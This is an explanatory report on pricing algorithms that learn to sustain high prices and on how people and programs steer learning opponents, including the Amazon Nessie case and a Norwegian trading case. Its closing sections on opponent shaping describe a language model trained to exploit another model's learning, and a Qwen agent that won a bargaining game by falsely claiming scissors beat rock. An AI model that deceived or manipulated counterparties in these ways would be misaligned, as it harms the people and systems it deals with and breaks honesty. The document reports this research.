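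A rival that never stops learning avoids the weakness that Rocher and colleagues exploited, but it can still learn to charge high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers in a market where buyers always buy from the cheaper seller, at any price up to a maximum. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm. The other draws its price from the same probability distribution in every round, regardless of what the first seller does.

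For example, suppose prices are whole numbers from 1 to 100. If both sellers kept undercutting each other, the price would fall to 1 or 2. Instead, one seller randomly charges 40 in 35 per cent of rounds, 60 in 25 per cent and 100 in 40 per cent. The learner does best by pricing just below one of these prices.

| Learner's price | Share of rounds in which it sells | Learner's average revenue | Other seller's average revenue |
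|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 100% | 39.0 | 0 |
| 59 | 65% | 38.35 | 14 |
| 99 | 40% | 39.6 | 29 |

The learner therefore settles on 99. The other seller makes its sales when it happens to charge 40 or 60. Buyers pay 68.6 on average, and both sellers earn far more than they would under competition. The learner earns more than the seller that steered it.

The learner keeps its price high because a lower one would earn it less, even though the other seller would never punish it for a price cut. Many economists reserve the word collusion for arrangements that firms sustain by rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. They expect prices to stay high without such threats only if some firm is failing to maximise its profit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices can stay high without either threats or such a failure. If the learner has no swap regret, the other seller can draw its prices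 from a fixed set of probabilities such that neither seller could gain noticeably by switching to any other algorithm. An algorithm with low swap regret, which protects its seller from exploitation, can therefore still leave buyers paying high prices.

The other seller doesn't have to plan carefully, because the result holds for any pricing policy that earns it at least as much as random pricing would. If the other seller chose every price from 1 to 100 equally often, the learner would settle near 50 and buyers would pay about 37 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues could prove only that prices reach a small fraction of the monopoly price, but their numerical work suggests that choosing each price with the right probability brings the average to at least 74 per cent of it. They extended the proof to markets where the more expensive seller keeps some buyers, as long as buyers are sensitive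 enough to price.

Prices fall to the competitive level in this market if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, or if neither has any swap regret. High prices depend on one seller learning while the other commits to a policy that accounts for that learning.

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, reached a more reassuring result for sellers that estimate demand from noisy sales data. If all sellers leave competitors' prices out of the estimate and experiment too little, prices can settle anywhere between competitive and collusive levels. But sellers that include competitors' prices earn strictly more than those that don't, so every seller has a reason to include them, and prices then become competitive. However, these sellers set prices only to maximise their expected revenue in the next round, not to influence what a competitor will learn, so the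 result doesn't rule out the steering that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues described.

### Does competition law cover one firm's steering?

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts don't treat it as an agreement when each firm sets prices expecting others to follow. *Algorithmic collusion* (Dorner, 2021) quotes an explanation from Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who thought such pricing undesirable but saw no workable way to order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Rocher and colleagues' attacker only takes those reactions into account, and its rival hasn't agreed to anything.

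Section 2 of the Act covers monopolisation by a single firm, but an attacker in a small market may have no monopoly to protect or build. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act is broader, prohibiting "unfair methods of competition", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used it against conduct similar to the shared strategy.

The FTC alleges that Amazon used a secret algorithm called Project Nessie to identify products for which other online shops would follow its price increases. According to Courthouse News, the agency claims that Amazon built the algorithm after learning that other shops' pricing algorithms tracked its prices. The FTC says Nessie cost Americans more than $1 billion. In a reply quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case*, Amazon said that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, that it had used Nessie to stop price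 matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels, and that it had stopped using it several years earlier.

Amazon (2024) asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that no court had ever held conduct lawful under the Sherman Act to be unfair under Section 5, and that Congress had given courts no standard for doing so. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2024) let the claim proceed. At that stage the court had to accept the FTC's factual allegations as true, so it decided only that the alleged conduct could amount to a violation.

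The ruling matters for unilateral steering because it did not require an agreement or a discussion of Amazon's market power (BCLP, *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts*, 2024). BCLP, a law firm whose partners include the FTC's former lead investigator in the case, says no federal court had upheld such a standalone claim in over 40 years. ITIF (2024), a think tank that criticised the ruling, describes the alleged conduct as facilitating tacit coordination with rivals.

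In Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Pricing in the Spotlight*, a researcher named Singh compares Nessie with simulations in which learning algorithms learned that rivals with simple rules would follow their price increases. All the sellers profited at buyers' expense, but Singh argues that a firm that works out its competitors' rules and responds to them isn't fixing prices.

The court has not yet settled the question. *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* (Koenig, 2026) reported that the trial was planned to start in late March 2027. Amazon later asked the judge to drop the Nessie claims before the trial, according to *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit* (Riley, 2026).

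European Union law also gives firms considerable freedom to set their own prices if they don't coordinate. Rocher and colleagues see two ways the law might still apply to the shared strategy. If the rival became aware that the attacker was manipulating its program, the two firms' conduct might count as a concerted practice under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The rival could then be liable too if it kept quiet because it was making money. If the attacker was dominant in its market, authorities might treat an algorithm that maximises both firms' profits as an abuse of that dominance, because it gives competitors less reason to become more efficient. Neither argument clearly covers a small firm that steers an unsuspecting rival.

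### Rules for the algorithms themselves

California and New York enacted laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers algorithms that two or more firms use, and New York's covers software that coordinates rents among landlords. Neither law seems to cover an attacker that runs its own program and watches public prices. According to Hartline and colleagues, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would go further by banning channels of communication between algorithms.

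Hartline and colleagues argue that a ban on all implicit exchange of information would conflict with learning. In one of their examples, scaled here to 1,000 rounds, a learner has three actions. The first earns 0.5 a round for the first 500 rounds and then loses 1 a round. The second loses 1 a round for the first 500 rounds and then earns 1 a round. The third always earns 0. Playing the same action in every round would earn at most 0 in total.

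A learner with no swap regret must play the first action throughout the first half, which earns it 250. It can keep playing that action for at most 250 rounds after the change, because beyond that the third action would have been a better substitute. It must play the second action in the remaining rounds, of which there are at least 250. It therefore finishes with 250 or more, which is possible only if it uses information from the other side's behaviour. The researchers proved that learning with no swap regret generates such information in some games against a broad class of other learners, including several common no-regret algorithms. They concede that these worst-case games may not resemble typical markets.

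They would prefer regulators to look at results. Auditors could test a firm's pricing data for swap regret, exempt algorithms that pass, and look more closely at vendors that supply several competitors. In the example with whole-number prices, the audit would have to include both sellers, because the learner that settled on 99 would pass. The seller with random prices earned 29 a round but could have earned 98 by always charging 98 against the same learner prices, so its regret would be 69 a round.

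## People playing against learning programs

People in experiments get far fewer tries than the simulated attacker that mapped its rival's pricing program. In the prisoner's dilemma studies, the programs extorted the people. Dürsch and colleagues instead looked for signs that people taught a program to give way. They had 681 people each run an imaginary firm against a program that followed a simple learning rule.

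### A market with two producers

Two firms make the same product for 40 rounds, and in each round both choose how many units to make. The price is 109 minus their combined output, but never less than zero, and each unit costs 1 to make.

| Person makes | Program makes | Person's profit | Program's profit | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 36 | 1,296 | 1,296 | Nash equilibrium |
| 27 | 27 | 1,458 | 1,458 | Highest joint profit |
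| 54 | 27 | 1,458 | 729 | The person leads and the program gives way |
| 54 | 54 | 0 | 0 | Neither gives way |

Suppose both firms make 36 units and the person then raises output to 54. The price falls, and the person earns 972 in that round, 324 less than before. But the program's most profitable response is to cut its output to 27. If it does, the person earns 1,458 a round, 162 more than at the start, and makes up the loss in two rounds.

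Most participants played online, at home or at work. They received no money, only a place on a public high-score table, and could play as often as they liked. One of them cared enough about the table to hack the system. Another 50 people played twice in a laboratory in Bonn, where the researchers paid them according to their profits, about €10 for half an hour.

The instructions told everyone that a computer ran the other firm with a fixed algorithm, which might depend on "a number of things". The instructions did not say which of five algorithms the computer used. After each round, people saw both firms' outputs and profits.

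| Rule | How the program sets its next output | Average output online (person / program) | Average output in the laboratory (person / program) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | The most profitable reply to the person's last output | 52 / 28 | 49 / 29 |
| Fictitious play | The most profitable reply to the whole record of the person's outputs | 46 / 32 | 41 / 34 |
| Trial and error | Four units up or down, in the same direction as before if profit rose and the other way if it fell | 49 / 32 | 38 / 35 |
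| Reinforcement learning | A random choice that favours outputs which, with their neighbours, have earned the most so far | 47 / 36 | 43 / 38 |
| Imitation | A copy of whichever firm's output earned more in the last round | 46 / 48 | 40 / 45 |

The idealised learner in the Top-then-Bottom game followed the fictitious play rule. Dürsch and colleagues added randomness to the four rules that had none, because people in a pilot study had guessed the algorithms too easily.

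### Who gave way

People produced more and earned more than the program, except against imitation. First-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit of 1,296 against best response, fictitious play and trial and error, so their high output reduced the program's profit without raising their own above the equilibrium level. People who played again averaged more than 1,296 against best response and fictitious play.

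The best-response program cut its output almost at once. Fictitious play took much longer, because each new output changes the program's record only a little. If we leave out the randomness and the program's starting assumptions, a person who made 36 units for ten rounds and then switched to 54 would earn less than 1,296 in each of the next 20 rounds, so switching that late would hardly be worthwhile in a 40-round game. Fictitious play also earned the most of any program, settling at just over 1,000 a round.

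People's profits varied most when they played against the reinforcement learning program. Of the 100 highest scorers, 52 faced that program, including the winner, who averaged 2,117 a round. The program happened to settle on about 10 units, and the winner played roughly the best reply to that. When asked how they had made their decisions, the winner said, in effect, that they used a rule of thumb. Dürsch and colleagues attribute this result to luck, so a high score against a learning program is weak evidence that someone taught the program.

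### Signs of deliberate teaching

High output could also reflect confusion or a wish to beat the machine. To separate teaching from skilful guessing, the researchers simulated a player who always knew the program's next output, including its random part, and chose the most profitable reply for that round alone. Although no real person could know this much, people who played again earned more than the simulated player against the programs that used best response, trial and error, and reinforcement learning. They could only have done so by influencing what the programs did later.

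Online players could choose to face the same program again, and those who had enjoyed beating it probably returned more often. Returning players' results are therefore better evidence of what a motivated person can do than of what most people do.

Some people held firm at a high output. Dürsch and colleagues counted players as leaders if they produced at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds. Against the best-response program, 19 per cent of first-time players and 32 per cent of repeat players met this standard. One of the most successful players produced 55 units in every round.

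Another player found a better plan, repeating four outputs with slight variations. Without the program's random part, the cycle works as follows.

| Person makes | Program makes | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The person first produces so much that the program's best reply is to produce nothing, and loses 108 in that round. While the program produces nothing, the person could earn 2,916 by making 54 units, but makes 70 instead so that the program makes only 19 units in the next round rather than 27. Over the cycle, the person averages 1,520 a round and the program about 420. The person could earn at most 1,458 a round with a fixed output, and Schipper showed mathematically that the best possible four-round cycle earns an average of 1,522. The person wrote "tried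 to trick him" and later "tricked him" in comments to the researchers.

This cycle works because the program responds only to the previous round. Deng and colleagues' ceilings don't protect such a program, because it can accumulate large regret.

People played less aggressively when their pay depended on their results. First-time players made about 43 units in laboratory sessions with this kind of pay and about 49 online. In two further sets of laboratory sessions, one with a flat payment of €10 and one with no payment, people made 48 or 49 units. The sessions with results-based pay are probably the better guide to real trade, and people in them still produced 17 per cent more than the equilibrium output.

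### Why imitation did not give way

Both firms sell at the same price and have the same costs, so whenever the price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more. An imitating program therefore copies the larger output. Suppose it is producing 40 units and a person tries to lead with 54. The person earns 756 and the program 560, so the program moves to 54 as well, and both earn nothing. If the person then cuts back to 36, the program earns 972 to the person's 648, so it stays at 54 and becomes the leader.

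People earned less than half as much against imitation as against best response, fictitious play or trial and error. Even the most successful players against imitation earned less than 1,296 a round, although a rounding error made the program slightly less aggressive than the researchers had intended. Some people learned to avoid triggering aggressive play from it. The share who kept their output at 30 or below for the first five rounds rose from 1 per cent of first-time players to 16 per cent of repeat players.

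An owner would give up a lot of profit for this protection. The program usually did better than the person, but both earned little, and their profits fell as the game went on. Against someone who kept making 54 units, an imitator would earn nothing, while a best-response program would earn 729. Imitation also requires both sides to have the same choices and to see each other's profits. Two producers may meet these conditions, but a selling agent can't copy its buyer because the two have different choices.

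### Teaching other people

Dürsch and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, in which people played a similar game against one another. Those people produced about 9 per cent less than the equilibrium output, whereas people playing against programs produced 33 per cent more. Dürsch and colleagues suggested that people facing a human opponent may care about fairness, fear retaliation, or think their opponent is harder to fool.

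People do teach one another in some games, however. *Dumbing down rational players* (Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) studied a 30-round game with three equilibria. Each player earned the most in the equilibrium where the other gave way. Before each round, players estimated how likely the opponent was to take each action, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. These estimates showed when players chose an action they expected to earn them less in that round. Players often did this when it could move the opponent towards their own preferred equilibrium. The more persistent ones tended to get the outcome they wanted, at the opponent's expense.

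### When there is little to teach

In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2002) found that people played similarly against other people and against two kinds of learning program. One program used reinforcement learning. The other also gave some credit to actions it hadn't taken, based on what they would have earned. The programs shifted towards the best reply when people played unevenly, but too weakly to earn noticeably more.

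Part of the difference comes from the games themselves. One of Shachat and Swarthout's two games was zero-sum, with each player choosing Left or Right. In equilibrium, both players choose at random, picking Left two thirds of the time. If one player predictably departs from this mix, the other's best reply can only hurt the player who departed. In the market game, the program benefits from giving way. Once the person is committed to 54 units, the program earns 729 by making 27 units and only 648 by staying at 36. A person can teach it to give way because both firms lose when they produce too much between them.

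The second game was not zero-sum, so this explanation doesn't apply. Each player could take a safe 1 or gamble for 2 or 0, depending on the other's choice. In equilibrium, both gamble half the time and average 1. Given these payoffs, someone who gambled at random slightly less than half the time could average almost 1.5 against an opponent who always gave the best reply. But the programs reacted so weakly that a person who tried this would have gained little.

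People can exploit some learning programs even in zero-sum games. Shachat and Swarthout review experiments by Messick and by Coricelli in which people beat fictitious play in such games. Fictitious play tends to repeat an action many times in a row, and people noticed this pattern. Messick's subjects won even more against a version that remembered only the last five rounds. People could exploit the program by predicting its next move, without training it to concede.

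A person's role in the game can matter as much as the program they play against. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had 76 people play 100 rounds against fictitious play and 100 against a program that also estimated how its own moves would change the person's. Both roles had the same equilibrium earnings. In one role, the action with the highest possible payoff was also the one to choose most often in equilibrium, and people earned more against fictitious play than against the more sophisticated program. In the other role, the action with the highest possible payoff was the one to choose least often, and people earned about the same against both programs.

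### Two day traders and a broker's program

Outside the laboratory, two Norwegian day traders made money by steering a program that didn't learn, according to a judgment of Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012). The broker Timber Hill ran the program, which offered to buy and sell certain shares on the Oslo exchange all day and earned the difference between its two prices. After each trade in some rarely traded shares, the program moved both prices by a fixed rule, regardless of how many shares were traded.

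For example, suppose the program buys at 99 kroner and sells at 101, and raises both prices by 1 after each sale. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 101, then makes four purchases of 10 shares at 102, 103, 104 and 105. The program's buying price is now 104. If it buys all 1,040 shares at that price, the trader makes 3,020 kroner. In practice, the program lowered its prices as the traders sold, so the last shares often fetched less than the first. The traders also used the scheme in reverse, selling first and buying back at lower prices.

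The small purchases changed only the program's current prices, though they resemble teaching in that the trader pays a little more each time to make a later deal better. The program followed the same rule before and after the scheme, so freezing it would not have stopped the traders. Because it didn't learn, they could repeat the trick, and prosecutors charged them with 72 instances over about four months. Their gross gains were about 243,000 and 156,000 kroner.

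The two traders didn't know each other and hadn't seen the program's code, but both noticed that the prices moved automatically after even the smallest trade. According to Information Age, one told a Norwegian newspaper that the system was "fairly obvious" and that after a few trades "you see how it behaves". They needed shares that few others traded, and had to finish within minutes, before someone else disturbed the prices. The exchange's surveillance system raised alarms several times, and in March 2008 the exchange briefly halted trading in one of the shares.

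In 2010 a court in Oslo convicted both men of market manipulation and gave them suspended prison sentences. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two. All five judges agreed that the trades met the legal definition of manipulation, because they sent misleading signals and produced artificial prices, but the majority thought the law was not meant to punish everything its wording covered. The traders had made real trades in the open, had done little harm to the wider market, and had exposed an inefficiency that Timber Hill then corrected. Judge Webster, who wrote for the majority and reached her conclusion with doubt, added that a firm might reasonably choose a cheap program and accept that others would sometimes profit from its weaknesses.

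In dissent, Judge Tønder argued that the traders had no legitimate reason to create artificial prices and should have reported the flaw to the financial regulator. He didn't accept that they had merely taken advantage of an unskilled trader, because a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped. A learning program might have stopped too, although a counterparty could then have tried to influence what it learned.

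The ruling is only limited reassurance for anyone who wants to steer an AI agent. It concerned criminal liability under the securities rules of the time, and the small scale of the trades counted in the defendants' favour. A large firm that did the same thing systematically would have a weaker case.

### What people needed to know

The traders and the people in the market game learned how the programs behaved by acting and watching the results. Against the two programs that were slowest to react, fictitious play and trial and error, more than 40 per cent of first-time players clearly experimented, varying their output at least twice as much in the first ten rounds as later. Seeing a longer record of past rounds may help people teach the programs. When Dürsch and colleagues showed players only the previous round, the players tended to produce slightly less, which the researchers took as a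 sign that teaching had become harder.

Repetition helped most against programs that responded quickly and predictably. The share of leaders was higher among repeat players than first-time players against best response and trial and error, but not against fictitious play. Even without teaching, people can take a long time to adjust. Shachat and Swarthout describe an experiment by Lieberman in which the opponent switched to an exploitable mix of actions after 100 rounds. People chose the best reply about 20 per cent of the time just after the switch and about 70 per cent of the time when the experiment ended 100 rounds later.

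More recent experiments vary the program's speed directly. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), people recruited online tried to keep a cost low while a program adjusted its own action in small steps to lower a different cost. When the program adapted slowly, the outcome was close to the Nash equilibrium. When it adapted faster, the outcome moved towards the one in which the person leads and the program replies. If the program replies almost instantly, a person can try different actions and keep the one whose reply suits them best, so they can lead without planning far ahead. People in a second group, who saw the whole cost landscape, ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium when the program was slow.

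*A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025) describes a program designed to reach the outcome that is best for the person. The participants had never played the game. They saw a circle whose size showed their current cost, and the researchers asked them only to keep it as small as possible. A person can therefore benefit from a program's learning without understanding it, if the designer built the program to accommodate them.

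There is much less evidence about people trying to teach language models over many rounds. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) used paid number-guessing contests, won by whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average guess, such as two thirds. Such contests can show what people expect of a language model, but not whether they would accept losses for several rounds to change how it plays.

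## A language model trained to steer another model's weight updates

People who played the market game learned by trial and error how a program reacted, and some used what they learned to teach it. Opponent shaping automates that search by rewarding an agent during training for its effect on what another agent learns. Researchers first did this with small programs in simple games. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) then tried it with two language models that both learned as they played.

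### Predicting the learner's next step

The first such method was LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). An ordinary reinforcement learner, which this literature calls a naive learner, treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment. It adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its expected payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂), holding the other player's parameters θ₂ constant. A LOLA agent instead raises

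V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the step the other player would take next if it were a naive learner. That step depends on how the LOLA agent plays, so the agent can adjust θ₁ partly to redirect it.

Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, because neither accounts for the other's learning. A LOLA agent that becomes readier to return cooperation moves the other player's next learning step towards cooperating, and gains from that. Two LOLA agents tend to learn tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) generalises LOLA's calculation. A change in the shaper's behaviour affects its payoff both directly and through the other player's internal state, which may consist of weights (as in LOLA), beliefs or a summary of past play.

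A LOLA agent needs the other player's payoffs, learning rate and parameters to calculate the step, although *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that one version estimates the parameters from observed play. The agent also looks only one update ahead and assumes that the other player is naive, even when that player is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant". It can lead to heavy losses in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. In a version where both players lose 100 if they crash, LOLA agents soon learn to drive straight on. This succeeds against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other lost an average of about 86 each.

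### Practising on real updates

That result comes from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), which drops the assumption about how the opponent learns. Its agent, M-FOS, treats each episode of the game as one move in a larger game. M-FOS chooses how to play the episode, and the opponent then updates as it normally would. The researchers train M-FOS to raise its total payoff over 100 such updates, then start again with a new opponent. M-FOS therefore learns from experience which sequences of play make opponents more profitable to play against. It doesn't need to predict the opponent's learning step, though in the simplest games it could see the opponent's current strategy.

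In Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. A lone defector loses nothing and a lone cooperator loses 3. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner averaged −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which never loses more than 2 per round. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating reliably, then alternated between an extortionate strategy and plain defection. Against an opponent that could see M-FOS's next strategy and jump almost straight to the best reply, M-FOS played something close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71. Because the naive learner updated too gradually to keep up with the switching, M-FOS could push the learner's average below −2, which extortion alone could not have done.

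M-FOS used one network to set its strategy between episodes and another to play. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, replaced both with a single network, SHAPER, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next. SHAPER uses its memory of the current episode to reward or punish recent moves, and its memory of earlier episodes to track how the opponent is changing. It needs only what it sees during play, but like M-FOS it has to practise against a supply of learning opponents. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) points out that such shapers also need retraining for each new game, and proposes a method that discovers an explicit update rule instead.

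### Two copies of a small language model

Garcia Segura and colleagues used copies of gemma-2-2b, a small open-weight model from Google, for both players in their experiments. Their method, ShapeLLM, writes the record of play into the prompt because language models of this kind have no counterpart to SHAPER's memory.

The prompt lists two possible moves and the points for each combination, without naming the game. The model replies with a single token, such as C or D. Any other reply scores one point less than the game's lowest payoff.

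The learner sees only the moves from the previous round. After every episode of 20 rounds, a standard reinforcement learning method called PPO updates a small set of weights added to the learner, making moves more likely if they led to more reward than expected. The original weights stay fixed. Five games run in parallel, so each update draws on 100 rounds.

The shaper sees the previous round too, and a running count of how often each combination has occurred, for example "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3". The count continues through all five episodes of a trial. PPO updates the shaper's weights only at the end of the trial, to raise its total reward over the five episodes. The shaper can therefore benefit from earning less in one episode if the learner's next updates lead to enough extra reward in later episodes.

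Garcia Segura and colleagues compared this arrangement with two naive learners in three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. In matching pennies, each player picks heads or tails, and the shaper wins a point from the learner if they match and loses one if they don't. In chicken, if one player drives straight and the other swerves, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both swerve they get 2 each, and if they crash they lose 5 each. The table shows average rewards per round after training and the average the learner could have guaranteed itself whatever the shaper did.

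| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner | Learner's guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |

These rewards come from games the pairs played after training, so they leave out any reward the shaper gave up while the learner was still changing.

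### How the learner came to cooperate for nothing

Both models cooperated often at the start of training on the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper then sharply reduced its cooperation, but for a time still cooperated enough to keep the learner cooperating. Finally, it slowly cooperated less until it defected nearly all the time.

The learner's training credits each move with later rewards in the episode, so a shaper can teach it to cooperate by cooperating in return, as an extortioner does. This doesn't explain why the learner kept cooperating for an average reward of 0.10 when it could have earned at least 1 by defecting.

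A likely reason is that the learner had almost stopped trying anything but cooperating. Judging by the average rewards, the shaper defected against a cooperating learner in about 97 per cent of rounds. At that rate, the learner would defect at most three or four times in the 100 rounds used for each update, leaving it few chances to learn that defecting earned a higher reward. The same difficulty appeared when the researchers listed the moves in reverse order in the prompt. Both models started out cooperating almost every time, and in some runs neither changed until the researchers added a reward for trying both moves.

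Press and Dyson's extortion strategy could have earned the shaper at most about 3.67 in this game, because the partner can always get at least 1 by defecting. The shaper earned more because the learner, like M-FOS's naive opponent, failed to respond to its losses in time.

In matching pennies, the learner could have broken even by choosing at random, but the shaper matched its move almost every time. The learner's choice must therefore have become nearly predictable from the previous round, which was all the learner saw. The researchers had already lowered the learning rate in this game because naive learners otherwise settled into predictable play even without a shaper.

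In Chicken, a simpler strategy was enough. The shaper soon stopped swerving, so the learner did best to swerve, which scored 1 instead of −5. The shaper scored no more than its Stackelberg value of 3, which it could have got by openly committing to drive straight. In the other two games, it far exceeded its one-round Stackelberg values of 1 and 0, so the learner lacked the protection that a no-regret learner with two actions would have had.

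### Extra information and different starting habits

The shaper had more information than the learner, which alone might have explained its advantage. To check, Garcia Segura and colleagues ran two naive learners again and gave one of them the running count for the current episode. Both still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma and stayed close to zero in matching pennies.

In chicken, however, the better-informed player averaged 2.60 and the other 1.38. The researchers suspected that the better-informed player started with a favourable bias, because it often chose to drive straight from the first round. They renamed the other player's moves N and M, which changed that player's starting habits. The better-informed player then earned 1.00 in every run, while the other earned 3.00. A ShapeLLM shaper facing an opponent with the same labels earned 2.99.

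The control rules out extra information within an episode as the whole explanation, but other differences remain. The shaper's count carried over between episodes, its reward covered the whole trial, and it updated a fifth as often. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, its learning rate was also a tenth of the learner's. A player that changes slowly can behave much like one that is committed to a strategy, so in chicken, where persistence is enough to win, a slow naive learner might have done nearly as well as a shaper.

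The researchers also used the choice of letters to test learners with different starting tendencies. They measured the model's initial choices for all 325 pairs of capital letters and picked pairs for which it initially chose the first move about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the three learners ended up earning 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07, while their shapers earned between 3.95 and 3.99. Learners that initially defected more needed a longer period of cooperation before the shaper could exploit them.

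These learners differed less than the target percentages suggest. In the prisoner's dilemma, the "50 per cent" learner initially cooperated about 66 per cent of the time and the "25 per cent" learner about 33 per cent, averaged over the prompts each could receive. All the learners also used the same model and learning rule. Presenting the payoffs as a table had a larger effect than the choice of letters, reducing the shaper's reward to 3.50 and raising the learner's to 0.53.

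### Shaping that benefits both sides

Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same method to help the learner in two other games. In the stag hunt, two hunters who both go for a stag get 4 each, and two who both go for hares get 1 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3. Two naive learners ended up hunting hares in nine runs out of ten, so they averaged 1.30. With a shaper, both players hunted stag and averaged 3.96.

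A partner that always hunted stag would presumably teach the learner the same lesson, because the learner's best reply is to hunt stag too. The researchers' modified prisoner's dilemma is a harder test. The learner's payoffs stayed the same, but the shaper got 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation. The shaper therefore had no reason to exploit a cooperating learner, but still had to teach it not to defect. Two naive learners with these payoffs earned 1 each, whereas the shaper earned 5.88 and its learner 2.86.

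The learner faced the same payoffs in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but earned 0.10 in one and 2.86 in the other because the shaper's objective differed. A supplier that expects to profit from a lasting partnership might resemble the second shaper. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs would not necessarily have worked as well. The researchers considered this, but found that the shaper would then cooperate and the learner would defect at equilibrium.

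A selfish shaper can still leave the learner better off. In a grid-world version of the prisoner's dilemma, Khan and colleagues' SHAPER averaged 22.4 per episode and its naive partner 21.5, while pairs without a shaper earned about 6 each. But in the Coin Game, where taking a coin can lower the other player's score, SHAPER earned 4.6 and its partner lost 3.4. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

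### What a real counterparty would need

M-FOS and SHAPER train against new opponents in every trial, so the finished shaper can apply what it learned to an unfamiliar learner. ShapeLLM probably trains each shaper against one continuing learner instead. Garcia Segura and colleagues write that the players receive their initial policies "at the beginning of training", and describe no reset between trials. They also test each shaper with the same learner it trained alongside. If the learner were reset for each trial, five small updates would have to turn a model that cooperated a third of the time into one that almost always did, which would be surprising.

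If the learner kept its weights throughout, the experiment shows what one model can do to another over a long series of interactions, but not that the trained shaper could exploit a new learner within five episodes.

The shaper had no access to the learner's weights or code, but it had advantages that a real counterparty might lack. Its prompt included both sides' payoffs. It was the learner's only opponent, so every example in the learner's training came from their games. It was also updated on a fixed schedule, once for every five of the learner's updates.

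The researchers adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and learners, partly because results with the default settings varied widely from run to run. A counterparty might therefore need several attempts, or a copy of the learner to practise on. A firm could make such a copy more easily if its rival used a public model with known training settings rather than a private system.

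The number of deals matters too. Training lasted 200 to 300 epochs, which would mean 20,000 to 150,000 rounds, depending on whether an epoch covers one learner update or a whole trial. A customer who placed ten orders a day would need more than five years to reach the lower figure, but two automated agents trading advertising space could reach it within days.

### Conversation, and models with fixed weights

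Garcia Segura and colleagues chose a small model to save computing power, and left open whether larger models would be harder to shape or better at shaping others. The models also could not write out their reasoning or talk to each other. A model that wrote out its reasoning might detect that the shaper kept defecting and stop cooperating, but conversation would give the shaper new ways to influence it.

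In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested a larger model on Trust-and-Split, a game in which players exchange messages. In each round, two players divide ten coins. Each privately draws rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values each at 1. Both send a message and then state how many coins they want. If their requests total more than ten, the coins are split in proportion to the requests. Together, the players earn the most by telling the truth about their hands and giving all the coins to whoever values them more, for an average of 50 each per round.

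The researchers trained an agent based on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model with fixed weights and a low reasoning setting. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model's reward rose above the larger one's, and the gap widened. The smaller model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and the larger model went along with this. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

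The smaller model had found a weakness in a larger model that had finished training, much as Rocher and colleagues' attacker did with a frozen pricing program. The larger model's size alone did not protect it from a false claim about a children's game. The smaller model did not change the larger model's weights, though, so the experiment does not show whether size protects a model that is still learning.

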